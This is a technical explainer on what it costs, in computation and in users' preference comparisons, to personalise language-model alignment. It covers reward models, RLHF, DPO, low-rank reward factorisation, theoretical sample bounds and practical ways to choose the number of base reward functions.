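# The cost of personalising language models: computation and preference samples

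## What it costs to personalise a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Developers then train it further, usually to give responses that people prefer on the whole, whereas personalisation aims to suit one person. For example, a personalised model would explain a technical term in two lines to a user who likes brevity and give a page of examples to a user who does not. Commercial assistants mostly attempt this by placing facts about the user in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* (2026). Another approach is to learn from the user's own judgements of responses, which requires both the user's answers and the computation to act on them.

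### From judgements to a trained model

A preference sample, or comparison, is one recorded judgement by a user, usually about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers rely on comparisons because people can recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can specify it.

A reward model turns such judgements into numbers. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one score for a response, and a higher score means that people should prefer the response more. To fit it, developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

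P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the chance that a user picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. They then have it write pairs of responses, collect people's choices between them, and fit the reward model to those choices. In the last stage, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores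 them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy near its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for responses similar to those in the comparisons. RLHF takes a lot of computation because developers must train several language models and generate text throughout the last stage.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective with less computation. Under the penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rearranging this relation expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the rescaling factor, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. They still need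 to collect those comparisons, but they need no separate reward model and generate no text during training.

Either method can change every weight in the model or only an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known kind of adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large, fixed weight matrix. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix has about 151 million weights, while two thin matrices of width 4 have about 98,000 in total.

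### One reward model for everybody

Standard RLHF pools everybody's comparisons and fits one global reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula includes the prompt and the two responses, but nothing about who chose between them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. The best fit scores the direct response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fit would be the same if everybody wavered and picked the direct response six times in ten. A global reward model cannot represent the difference between these populations, so training treats a settled disagreement as random error.

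Training the policy can amplify the majority's preference. Halpern and colleagues point out that a small gap in reward may shift a lot of probability when the KL penalty is weak. If 60% of users prefer one style and 40% prefer another, and the model starts out equally likely to produce either, then with a penalty weight (β) of 0.1 the optimal policy favours the majority's style by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1. The other 40% of users would then see the style they prefer in fewer than 2% of responses.

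With more than two possible responses, the global model favours compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating another one. Suppose 51% of users rank three responses A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority puts A first, but A beats a randomly chosen rival only 51% of the time, while B does so about 75% of the time, so B gets the highest reward. B may be a sensible choice for a notice that everyone has to read, but it is harder to defend in a private conversation with one of the 51% who prefer A.

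### When personalising is worth it

Gârbacea's argument for personal preferences starts from this "average user", who may match no real person. The more traits are considered, the fewer users belong to the majority on all of them. If users split 60 to 40 independently on formality, detail and communication style, only 22% are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea adds that the people who supply comparisons are predominantly Western, educated and English-speaking, so the users a global model serves badly are not a random sample.

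Gârbacea sets limits on this position. Tone, length, format and level of expertise can vary with individual taste, but factual accuracy and protection against harm to others should stay the same for every user. Value-laden topics need safeguards because a model that knows a person well can also manipulate them. The most practical objection is that present models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea replies that these users have never seen the alternative, so they cannot judge what they are missing.

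For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to converse with language models and rate the responses. Two years later, 530 of them returned for Kirk and colleagues' *PRISM-X* experiment and talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic model, one that received a description of the user in its prompt, one fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and one fine-tuned with a small learned component for each participant. On a scale of 0 to 100, the personalised fine-tuned model scored 5.8 points above the generic one, and the one fine-tuned on everyone's ratings scored 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the improvement therefore required no information about the individual. The prompted model scored lower than the generic one, largely because its responses were shorter.

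This is one experiment with a small model (8 billion parameters) and modest data per person, so it does not settle what personalisation could achieve. But it weakens the claim that individual adaptation routinely brings large gains. To be worth buying, a personalised method has to beat good training on diverse pooled data, which needs no extra computation or preference samples for each user.

Personalisation can help only if users disagree. If they all rank the responses alike, a good global reward model is already right for each of them, and any computation or preference samples used to fit individuals are wasted. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proved a related condition for a common design in which all users share a small set of base reward functions, and a few weights for each user determine how much each function counts. The condition is that the weights of the user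 population, taken together, cover every direction of reward that can change which response is best. If this holds, a simple learner's total loss of reward stays bounded however long it runs; otherwise, the loss keeps growing for every learner in a broad class. The proof assumes a clear gap between each user's best response and the runner-up, which near-ties in real use would violate.

### A separate model for each user

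When users disagree, the obvious remedy is to train one model per person. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the field's goal as a set of policies, one for each user. They also note that a single person's interactions are often too few for a model to learn anything meaningful from them.

The standard estimate of how many comparisons are too few comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Larger reward models needed nearly as many. Four passes over the same data brought no improvement, whereas four times as much data helped substantially, so extra computation did not make up for missing data. The labels came from a large "gold" reward model rather than people,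 and the result is four years old, so 2,000 is best read as an order of magnitude. Later comparisons also add less than early ones. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, until the limit on how far the policy may move becomes the constraint. By that rule, going from 2,000 to 200,000 comparisons improves performance by about 27%.

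If each comparison takes 30 seconds, a user needs 10 minutes for 20 comparisons and about 17 hours for 2,000. That assumption is reasonable for short responses but optimistic for long ones. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds per pair to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. At that pace, 20 comparisons take 2 hours 20 minutes and 2,000 take 233 hours.

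Existing datasets contain far fewer preferences per person. PRISM participants spent an average of 70 minutes completing a survey and rating responses that the researchers had kept to about 50 words. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) turned these ratings into comparisons for 1,232 training users, with an average of 22.1 preferences each, or about 1% of 2,000. At that rate, a participant would need about 90 sessions to provide enough preferences for their own reward model.

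Computation is a problem even after users have given their answers. Rezk and colleagues consider reinforcement learning for each user infeasible at scale because it needs orders of magnitude more computation than steering one shared model as it generates text. The alternative is to share most of the learning across users. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a method with base reward functions needed about 25 times less data from each user to match separate reward models in tests with simulated users.

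### Five costs

Sharing moves costs around, and a fair comparison of methods has to count all of them. There are five:

Total cost = S + U × (n × A + F + M) + R × G

S is the cost of shared training, which the developer pays once. It covers both data and computation. For the data, paying 1,500 PRISM participants £9 an hour for 70 minutes each comes to £15,750.

U is the number of new users, people whose data was not used in the shared training. Each of them gives n answers, and each answer takes an amount A of the user's time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the need to compare responses from the model being trained among the main difficulties of preference data. A developer who replaces the model may therefore have to ask users for new answers.

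F is the computation needed to fit the individual part. Fitting can involve training an adapter or only solving for a few user weights. In-context learning needs no fitting, because it puts the user's past examples into the prompt and leaves all weights unchanged.

M, the storage per user, varies enormously. Hu and colleagues report that a full copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes 350 gigabytes, while an adapter takes 35 megabytes. A million users would need 350 petabytes of full copies, or 35 terabytes of adapters plus one copy of the model. Storing six weights per user, at four bytes each, would take 24 megabytes for all million users. Merging an adapter into the model avoids any added delay, but the merged model then serves only that user, so systems built to serve many people at once, such as *S-LoRA* (2023), keep the adapters separate. Gârbacea cites S-LoRA's capacity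 to serve thousands of adapters on one graphics processor as evidence that personalisation can scale.

G is the extra computation per response, and R is the number of responses. In-context learning increases G by lengthening every prompt. Reward-guided decoding increases G by computing a reward score as the text grows, which it adds to the model's own probability to choose each next token.

The table below uses assumed prices to show how the balance between these costs shifts. Shared training costs £20,000. Each user makes 20 comparisons of 30 seconds each, which cost £1.50 in total at the PRISM rate of pay. Fitting and storage cost a penny each, and every user requests 1,000 responses at an extra 0.1 pence per response.

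| Cost | Ten users | One million users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Users' answers | £15 | £1,500,000 |
| Fitting | £0.10 | £10,000 |
| Storage | £0.10 | £10,000 |
| Computation for responses | £10 | £1,000,000 |
| Total | £20,025 | £2,540,000 |

Shared training makes up almost the whole cost for ten users, but under 1% for a million. With a million users, the users' preference answers are the largest cost until each user has requested 1,500 responses, after which computing the responses costs more. A company's accounts would usually leave out the answers, since users are rarely paid for them, but the million users would still have spent about 167,000 hours answering.

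Separate models can make sense for small groups. Answers to 2,000 comparisons cost £150 per user, so the answers for ten separate models cost £1,500, far less than the £20,000 for shared training. On the cost of answers alone, sharing becomes cheaper only above about 135 users. A small team might reasonably skip the shared model if each member is willing to spend 17 hours answering comparisons, but few members of the public would agree to that.

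Most methods therefore lie between one model for everyone and one model per user, and they face a trade-off in choosing the number of base reward functions, J, which is the rank of the preference model. A higher rank lets the model represent a wider range of preferences, but every added function brings another user weight to estimate, mainly from the user's own answers. If J is too small, people with different tastes end up with the same reward function. A J that is too large for the number of answers makes the weights fit chance patterns in a few choices, so they predict the next choice badly. The important measure is sample efficiency, which is how well a method predicts or serves a user for a given number of that user's answers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, call it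 essential because human judgements remain slow and expensive to collect.

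## How detailed a preference model a few answers can support

The number of base reward functions is one of several settings that determine how much a model can express about a user. A developer can fit nothing for each user, a whole model, or something in between. The table below orders six choices by expressiveness. Its example figures assume one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix (a common size in models with 8 billion parameters), six base reward functions and an adapter of width 4.

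| Individual part | Numbers to fit per user | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| None (global reward model) | 0 | Any disagreement between users |
| Membership of a group | 1 label | A taste between the groups or outside them |
| Weights on base reward functions | 6 | A taste outside the span of the base functions |
| Nonlinear user vector | 6 | A taste unlike those the shared network learned from its training users |
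| Adapter | 32,768 | A change that needs more than four directions in the matrix |
| Full model | 16.8 million | Only what the architecture cannot compute |

### What each choice leaves out

A global reward model treats every disagreement as random error. Modelling users by group can represent disagreement between groups, but it gives all members of a group the same reward function. If one group likes brief, formal responses and another likes long, casual ones, a user who wants long, formal responses fits neither. Covering every combination of seven two-way traits would take 128 groups. Seven base reward functions, one per trait, can represent all 128 combinations and the intermediate preferences.

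A weighted mix gives user u the reward

r_u = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Jφ_J

where the φs are the base reward functions and the λs are the user weights. The span of the base functions is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. If no base function responds to humour, no weights can make the model reward it, however many answers the user gives.

Restrictions on the weights narrow the range further. Two methods, LoRe and PAL, require weights that are at least zero and sum to one, so every user must be a weighted average of the shared prototypes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, acknowledge that their model does not generalise to new users outside that range. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured the effect with simulated users who had opposite tastes. With a single base function,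 LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices correctly, no better than chance, because a non-negative weight cannot turn a liking into a dislike. A single function with weights of either sign reached 89.0%, which LoRe needed two functions to match.

People often want a moderate amount of something. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, describe such tastes with an ideal point, where the user likes a response less the further it lies from their ideal. They point out that a traditional low-rank model cannot represent such tastes, since a positive weight on length always favours the longer response. But a model can represent an ideal length with just two base functions, length and squared length. If x is a response's length and a is the user's ideal length, the reward −(x − a)² equals −x² + 2ax − a², and the last term cancels when two responses are compared.

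A nonlinear user vector goes into a neural network together with the prompt and the response, so a few numbers can describe a curved family of tastes. For example, varying one number, a, gives every reward of the form −|x − a|, whereas no finite set of base functions can be combined linearly to reproduce all of these exactly. But six numbers still describe only a six-dimensional family, and the network learns that family from its training users.

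Adapters and full models can learn preferences that nobody in the training data had, but one user's answers then have to determine thousands or millions of parameters. The separate reward models that Shenfeld and colleagues tested each needed more than 500 answers to reach full performance.

### How many users n answers can tell apart

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. A user's n answers can form at most 2^n different records, and a method that uses only the answers must treat two users with the same record alike. Five answers can therefore distinguish at most 32 preference profiles, and 20 answers can distinguish at most about a million.

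Suppose each of J user weights lies between 0 and 1, and a developer needs to know it to within a step of size ε. Each weight then has 1/ε possible values, which makes (1/ε)^J profiles in total. Telling them apart takes

J × log₂(1/ε) bits.

Specifying six weights to a precision of 0.1 takes about 20 bits, and therefore at least 20 answers, since each answer gives at most one bit. Twenty weights take about 66 bits at the same precision, and the 32,768 numbers in the adapter would take about 109,000. Choosing among eight groups takes only 3 bits.

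Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, apply the same argument to rankings. They assume that every object has a known position in a space of d dimensions and that a user ranks objects by their distance from an ideal point. The number of possible rankings of m objects then grows like m^(2d), so finding a user's ranking takes at least about 2d × log₂ m answers. For 1,000 objects in two dimensions, that is about 40 answers, whereas finding an arbitrary ranking of 1,000 objects takes more than 8,500. The number of answers needed depends mainly on the number of dimensions and very little on the number of objects.

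These figures are minimums, and real questionnaires need more questions. Each comparison cuts the space of tastes in two with a flat boundary. Twenty such cuts divide a six-dimensional space into at most 60,460 regions, so most of the roughly one million possible sets of answers match no possible taste. Massimino and Davenport used this counting method to prove a higher minimum for questions fixed in advance. If tastes lie within a radius R in J dimensions, any list with fewer than (2/e) × (R/ε) × J questions leaves two users who are at least ε apart but give identical answers. With six dimensions and ε at a tenth of R, the minimum is 44 questions, whereas counting bits alone gives 26. Choosing each question based on earlier answers substantially reduces the number needed.

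Noise in the answers raises the number needed much more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user picks the better of two responses 73% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. An answer this unreliable carries at most 0.16 bits, so the 20 bits for six weights would take about 125 answers. Users answer more reliably when the difference in reward is larger, but the developer can often predict those answers already, and then they add little.

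Prior knowledge reduces the number of answers needed. If shared training has shown that most users have similar preferences, a new user's answers only need to distinguish among a narrow range of possibilities. The prompts that users write can also reveal something about them, since the one-bit limit applies only to the choice itself. These effects may explain a result in *P-GenRM* (2026), which describes a reward model that generates an account of a user's preferences from a few comparisons. The model's accuracy on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, was 59.8% with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Three choices can separate only eight profiles, so either the users differ in a few coarse ways or the model learns a good deal from the text around the choices.

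### Missing tastes and badly estimated weights

Counting bits gives a minimum number of answers for a given J. To find the best J for a given number of answers, it helps to split the error in a user's estimated reward into error from what the model cannot represent and error from poorly estimating what it can.

Imagine that users' tastes vary along many independent directions, in order of importance. The first direction carries half of the variance between users, the second a quarter, and the j-th carries 2^−j. A model with the first J directions misses everything after them, which adds up to 2^−J. Suppose also that each weight it estimates from n answers brings an error of 1/n. The total error is then

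2^−J + J/n.

| Base functions (J) | Missing taste | Total error, 20 answers | Total error, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The best choice is four functions with 20 answers and six with 100. With 20 answers, one function leaves too much error unremoved, while ten add so much that the total is almost as high. With n answers, the J-th function removes 2^−J of error and adds 1/n, so it is worth including as long as J is below log₂ n. Doubling the number of answers therefore supports only one more function, and 2,000 answers support only ten.

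The variance in real preferences may fall more slowly from one direction to the next than this calculation assumes. If the j-th direction carried 1/(j(j + 1)) of the variance, the best J for 100 answers would be nine, and the error would be 0.19 rather than 0.08. The calculation also makes the idealised assumptions that shared training has found the right directions exactly and that the questions are equally informative about all of them.

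The estimation error of 1/n is also optimistic, because it assumes that users report their reward directly, with noise of variance 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a binary choice gives at most a quarter as much information as such a report, so 20 answers give no more information than five reports. The best J then falls from four to two.

The assumption that matters most in practice is that the developer estimates each weight from the answers alone. A common alternative is regularisation, a penalty that pulls uncertain weights towards the population average. If a direction has variance v between users and the penalty matches it, the remaining error is v/(1 + nv). This is always less than v, the error from leaving the direction out, so adding a function never increases the error. With 20 answers, the total error is 0.21 for four functions and 0.20 for ten. A developer who regularises well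 can therefore safely set J somewhat too high. But this requires a good estimate, from the training users, of how much users vary in each direction.

Eldagla and colleagues saw this difference in real preferences. They fitted LoRe and their own method, which penalises large weights, to answers from 200 participants in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training data but 61% on held-out comparisons, while the penalised method reached 72.5% and 67%. With one base function, LoRe nearly matched the pretrained reward model that both methods started from, but with five or more it was about three percentage points worse. The penalised method was three points better than the pretrained model with any number of base functions up to 20. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to regularisation rather than to the number of functions.

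### What the theorems guarantee

Several groups have proved how the number of answers must grow with the number of user weights. Their results give stronger support for the J/n in the worked example, but each result depends on conditions that real data may not meet.

Chen and colleagues analyse a version of PAL in which a shared linear map transforms response embeddings, the lists of D numbers that a language model computes for each response. Every user has an ideal point, which is a weighted average of J shared prototypes. With N training users who give n answers each, the excess risk (the expected loss above that of the best model of the same form) is at most of the order of

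√((D² + JD + JN) / (Nn))

if one ignores logarithmic factors. The numerator counts what the model has to learn: D² numbers for the shared map, JD for the prototypes and J weights for each of the N users. The denominator is the total number of answers. Once N reaches the order of D², the shared parts cost each user almost nothing and the bound becomes √(J/n). The number of answers per user then has to grow in proportion to J. An earlier analysis without prototypes had it growing in proportion to D, which is often in the thousands.

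For a new user, the corresponding bound is

√((D² + DJ²)/N) + √(J/n).

The new user's answers reduce only the second term. The first term is the error in the shared model, which in this bound shrinks only as more people join the training data. More answers from the existing training users should also help, but the bound does not reflect this.

Meeting the condition on N would take something like 17 million training users for an embedding with 4,096 numbers. The 1,500 participants in PRISM would be enough only for embeddings of about 39 numbers. Chen and colleagues also assume that the responses in each comparison are drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere, but real responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other. Because excess risk compares a model only with others of the same form, the bounds do not account for any taste that the prototypes cannot express.

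The constants are also loose. The loss in the theorem lies between 0 and 1, but the new user's term, with its constant, can exceed 1 until the user has given nine answers per prototype. Results in practice can be much better. Chen and colleagues tested summaries of Reddit posts on simulated users who preferred either longer or shorter ones. After ten answers from each new user, a model with two prototypes predicted 91.6% of their choices, compared with 92.8% for training users. This was an easy case, however, because each user's taste was a single bit.

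Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, went a step further and bounded the quality of the resulting policy. In their model, a shared function turns each response into J features, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them. The shared function may be nonlinear. For a new user, the expected reward lost in comparison with a target policy, such as the best one for that user, is at most of the order of

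C × √(J × log(complexity) / (Nn) + J/n).

"Complexity" measures how many shared functions the developer is choosing between. The factor C is large when the comparisons include few responses like those a good policy would write. Park and colleagues also proved that, on some problems, every method loses at least a constant times √(J/n), so no algorithm can remove the dependence on J in general.

The upper bound assumes that users' true rewards have exactly this form, so again there is no error from missing tastes. It also assumes that the training users' weights spread fairly evenly over all J directions, that the data determine the shared features up to a rotation, and that averages over the sample are close to the true ones. When the features are a linear function of the embedding, the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of √J. With nine base functions, the guarantee would require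 nine times as many answers as the lower bound, and nobody has shown which figure is right. Other constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards, because near-certain choices give little information about the size of a weight. If rewards run from −2 to 2, these constants multiply the new user's part of the bound by more than 50.

Park and colleagues separately bound the error when users are sorted into groups that each share a reward function. With more groups, the members of each are more alike, so treating them the same causes less error, but the developer has more reward functions to estimate. The bound reflects this trade-off, but it falls only with the fourth root of the number of answers, so halving it takes 16 times as many. They attribute the slow rate mainly to the proof, which has to allow for every possible assignment of users to groups.

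Both analyses leave out tastes that the model cannot express. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, include them. Each user has an adapter made of two thin matrices of width k; all users share one of the matrices and each has their own version of the other. For a weight matrix of size d₁ by d₂, the number of answers per user has to grow in proportion to

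- d₁d₂ for a full model,
- k(d₁ + d₂) for separate adapters,
- kd₁/N + kd₂ for adapters with a shared matrix.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a width of 4 and 1,000 users, training the full matrix takes 16.8 million parameters per user, separate adapters take 32,768, and adapters that share one thin matrix take about 16,400. Sharing saves only about half over separate adapters because each user still needs their own copy of the other thin matrix. The saving is far larger when the adapted layer has a single output, as the last layer of a reward model does, because the shared figure then drops to about 20 parameters per user. This case is essentially the weighted mix that Park and colleagues studied.

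The shared adapter needs fewer answers but introduces a bias. If every user's ideal change to the weight matrix is placed side by side in one large matrix, a singular value decomposition breaks that matrix into separate patterns, each with a size called its singular value. The bias arises because the shared adapter can keep only k of these patterns. If T is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, the bias in the average user's result is of the order of (T/N)^(1/4), and collecting more answers does not remove it. The bound for an individual has a further term for how badly the k patterns fit that person, so someone with unusual tastes can get a poor result even when the average is good.

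Liu and colleagues' result is more realistic because it does not require users to share an exact low-rank structure, but it does assume that rewards change smoothly with the weights, that sample averages are reliable, and that training finds the best possible fit. The bias term is very conservative because it contains a fourth root. If the discarded patterns average 0.01 per user, the fourth root is still 0.32. The bound also gets worse when the k-th pattern is weak, so choosing a large k is not a safe way to reduce the bias. Liu and colleagues state that the number of answers grows with 1/ε for a target error of ε, but the square root in their theorem implies 1/ε², in which case halving the error would take four times as many answers.

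The experiment used the five most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the shared adapter predicted 74.7% of choices, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method. This supports sharing, but these annotators had supplied far more answers than an ordinary user would.

### Choosing the number of base functions

The theorems describe how the required number of answers grows, but their constants are too large for a developer to choose J without data.

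Shenfeld and colleagues tested different numbers of base functions on PRISM. Their method needs many users' judgements of the same pair of responses, which PRISM lacks because its participants each held their own conversations. They therefore had a language model play the participants, based on what each had said about themselves, and collected 50 simulated judgements for each of about 2,300 pairs. Each new user in the test supplied 40 answers. Predictions improved as the number of base functions rose to six, and the gains shrank after that.

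The singular values of the training data, arranged as a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, indicated about the same number. A few large singular values represent widespread patterns of disagreement, and a long, flat tail represents mostly noise and individual quirks. The bend between them, called the elbow, was close to six. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using the elbow to choose J without training a model for each candidate value.

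This evidence is useful, but it comes from simulated people. Users simulated by a language model from short profiles may disagree with one another in fewer ways than real people do, which would place the elbow too early. Performance also levelled off after six functions rather than falling, which is expected because the method penalises large user weights.

A more basic limitation is that the elbow indicates only how many directions of taste the training data can reveal, while the best J also depends on n, the number of answers a new user gives. In the worked example, each direction is half as important as the one before, so there is no clear elbow, yet the best J rises from four to six as the answers increase from 20 to 100. The elbow is therefore a good place to start the search, but the right J may be lower when a user gives very few answers.

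Validation on new users takes n into account. The developer sets some users aside and trains the base functions on the rest, once for each candidate J. The developer then fits each held-out user's weights to as many answers as a real user would give, and tests the result on that user's remaining comparisons. The test prompts should also be new. Eldagla and colleagues warn that if the same responses appear in both training and test data, a model can memorise which ones tend to win.

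Small differences in such a test mean little. Eldagla and colleagues found that the random starting point of training alone shifted validation accuracy by about three percentage points, while the settings they were comparing differed by only about 0.1 points. They therefore started every run from the same point. Sampling error also matters. At an accuracy of 60%, it takes about 9,600 independent comparisons to reduce the standard error to half a percentage point. In *P-GenRM*, accuracy rose from 72.7% without user prototypes to 74.3% with 50 and fell to 73.5% with 125, but each figure has a margin of error of more than 1.5 points. When several values of J perform about equally well, the smallest is the sensible choice because it requires the least input from the user.

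If J is too small, accuracy is mediocre on both training and held-out comparisons, and it stops improving after a few answers. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulation with several prototypes of taste, where a model with only one was about seven points less accurate. Average accuracy can hide the problem, so it helps to check accuracy for each user. If the model keeps mispredicting a group's preferences even after many answers, that group probably has a taste outside the model's span.

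If J is too large, training accuracy is much higher than held-out accuracy, as it was for LoRe. The user weights also change a lot when the developer fits them to a different half of the same person's answers. With only a few answers, the personalised model may do worse than the global one. More answers, a stronger penalty or a smaller J would each help.

Faulty data can make both the elbow and validation unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published code formatted preferred responses as ordinary text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Because the test data had the same fault, held-out accuracy was about 98%. It fell to about 59% after the correction. The fault had also made all the base functions converge on one direction, so a developer might have concluded that a single function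 was enough.

The candidate values of J should include 0, the global reward model, which was the best choice for Eldagla and colleagues' method on two datasets. Removing the individual part of their fitted model changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points. Lack of data is an unlikely explanation, since the typical user had 225 comparisons and even those with more than 250 showed no gain. For new users with five answers each, fitting individual weights reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. Individual weights gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either, which has far fewer answers per person. The method did recover strong individual preferences that the researchers had planted in the PRISM data, so it can find large differences. It may still miss weaker ones, or those that a linear function of one model's embeddings cannot express.

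## Learning reward functions that many users share

Choosing the number of base reward functions leaves open what they should measure. A developer could define them by hand, with one function for brevity, another for formality and so on, but the model could then represent only the differences that the developer had thought of. Reward factorisation learns the functions from many users' comparisons instead. It writes user u's reward for a response y to a prompt x as

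r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of J scores, one from each base function, and w_u is the list of the user's J weights. The dot product multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so this is the earlier weighted mix in shorter notation. All users share φ, but each user has their own w_u.

### From ranking films to scoring text

The approach comes from recommender systems, where researchers call it collaborative ranking. In the case of films, users' rewards form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Each user compares only a few pairs of films, which reveals little of the table. *Preference Completion* (2015) describes how to estimate the full table from these comparisons by assuming that it has low rank, which means that every row is a weighted mix of the same few rows.

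A table of rewards for 1,000 users and 10,000 films has 10 million cells. With six base functions, a model can describe the whole table using six weights per user and six scores per film, or 66,000 numbers. The model learns a film's scores from some users' comparisons and can then predict the reward for a user who has never seen the film.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to language models. The main obstacle was the number of items, because an item is now a prompt together with a response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and texts of 2,048 tokens, the number of possible items has more than 9,200 digits, so no table could have a column for each. *LoRe* replaces the columns with a neural network that computes the J scores from the text, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

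Bose and colleagues describe three ways to build this network. The one that takes the least computation uses an existing reward model to embed each response and trains a single matrix that turns the embedding's 4,096 numbers into J scores. A more flexible version replaces the matrix with a small neural network, and the one that takes the most computation also trains adapters in the earlier layers of the reward model. The experiments used the first version. With ten base functions and 1,000 training users, it has about 51,000 numbers to train, compared with about 2.4 million for the version of PAL that Bose and colleagues tested. Because the embeddings never change, the developer needs to run the reward model only once for each response.

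### Training the functions and the weights together

Joint training starts with rough values for φ and for every training user's weights. For each comparison, it computes the difference in reward using the weights of the user who answered, then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert that difference into a predicted probability of the user's answer. Training then adjusts both φ and that user's weights to make the actual answer more probable. LoRe averages the error within each user before summing across users, so a person who answered 500 questions counts no more than one who answered five.

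Fitting the user weights and the base functions together is harder than fitting either alone, because the reward depends on their product. With one user and one base function, a weight of 1 and a score difference of 1 give the same reward difference as a weight of −1 and a score difference of −1. Halfway between these two solutions, both numbers are zero and the model predicts 50% for every comparison. The error therefore has separate minima with higher error between them. The starting point determines which minimum training reaches, and some are much worse than others.

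Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, dealt with this by choosing a better starting point. They applied a singular value decomposition to the training answers, arranged by user and pair of responses as before. The J strongest patterns gave initial weights for the users and initial scores for the pairs. The network first learned to reproduce those scores from the text, and then joint training refined the network and the user weights on the actual comparisons. This starting point is rough because it treats each yes or no as a probability, but it captures the main patterns of disagreement.

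PReF also penalises large user weights. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models on the same data from different random seeds, with and without each of these measures. The models' accuracy varied much more without the decomposition, especially for new users, and it also varied more without the penalty. Another option is to alternate between fitting the weights with the shared functions fixed and updating the functions with the weights fixed, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for image generation. Fitting the weights is then easy, but the whole procedure can still end in a poor local minimum.

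Even a perfect fit does not determine the base functions uniquely. Doubling every function and halving every weight leaves all the rewards unchanged. More generally, any invertible J by J matrix can recombine the functions without changing the rewards, provided the weights are adjusted to match. For example, a user with a weight of 3 on brevity and 1 on formality has the same rewards as one with a weight of 2 on their sum and 1 on brevity minus formality. The penalty discourages extreme scales, but it does not distinguish between rotations of the functions, because a rotation leaves the overall size of the weights unchanged.

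A user's weights therefore make sense only with the base functions they came from. A developer who retrains φ has to refit every user's weights, which requires keeping the users' original answers. A learned base function also need not correspond to any taste that has a name, so interpreting it takes an extra step. Shenfeld and colleagues extracted the directions along which the scores varied most and asked GPT-4 to describe what separated the highest-scoring responses from the lowest. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were among the attributes the researchers had built into their simulated data.

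### Fitting a new user by hand

With φ fixed, only a new user's weights are unknown. Finding them is a logistic regression with J inputs. This problem is convex, so any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum, and the starting point no longer matters.

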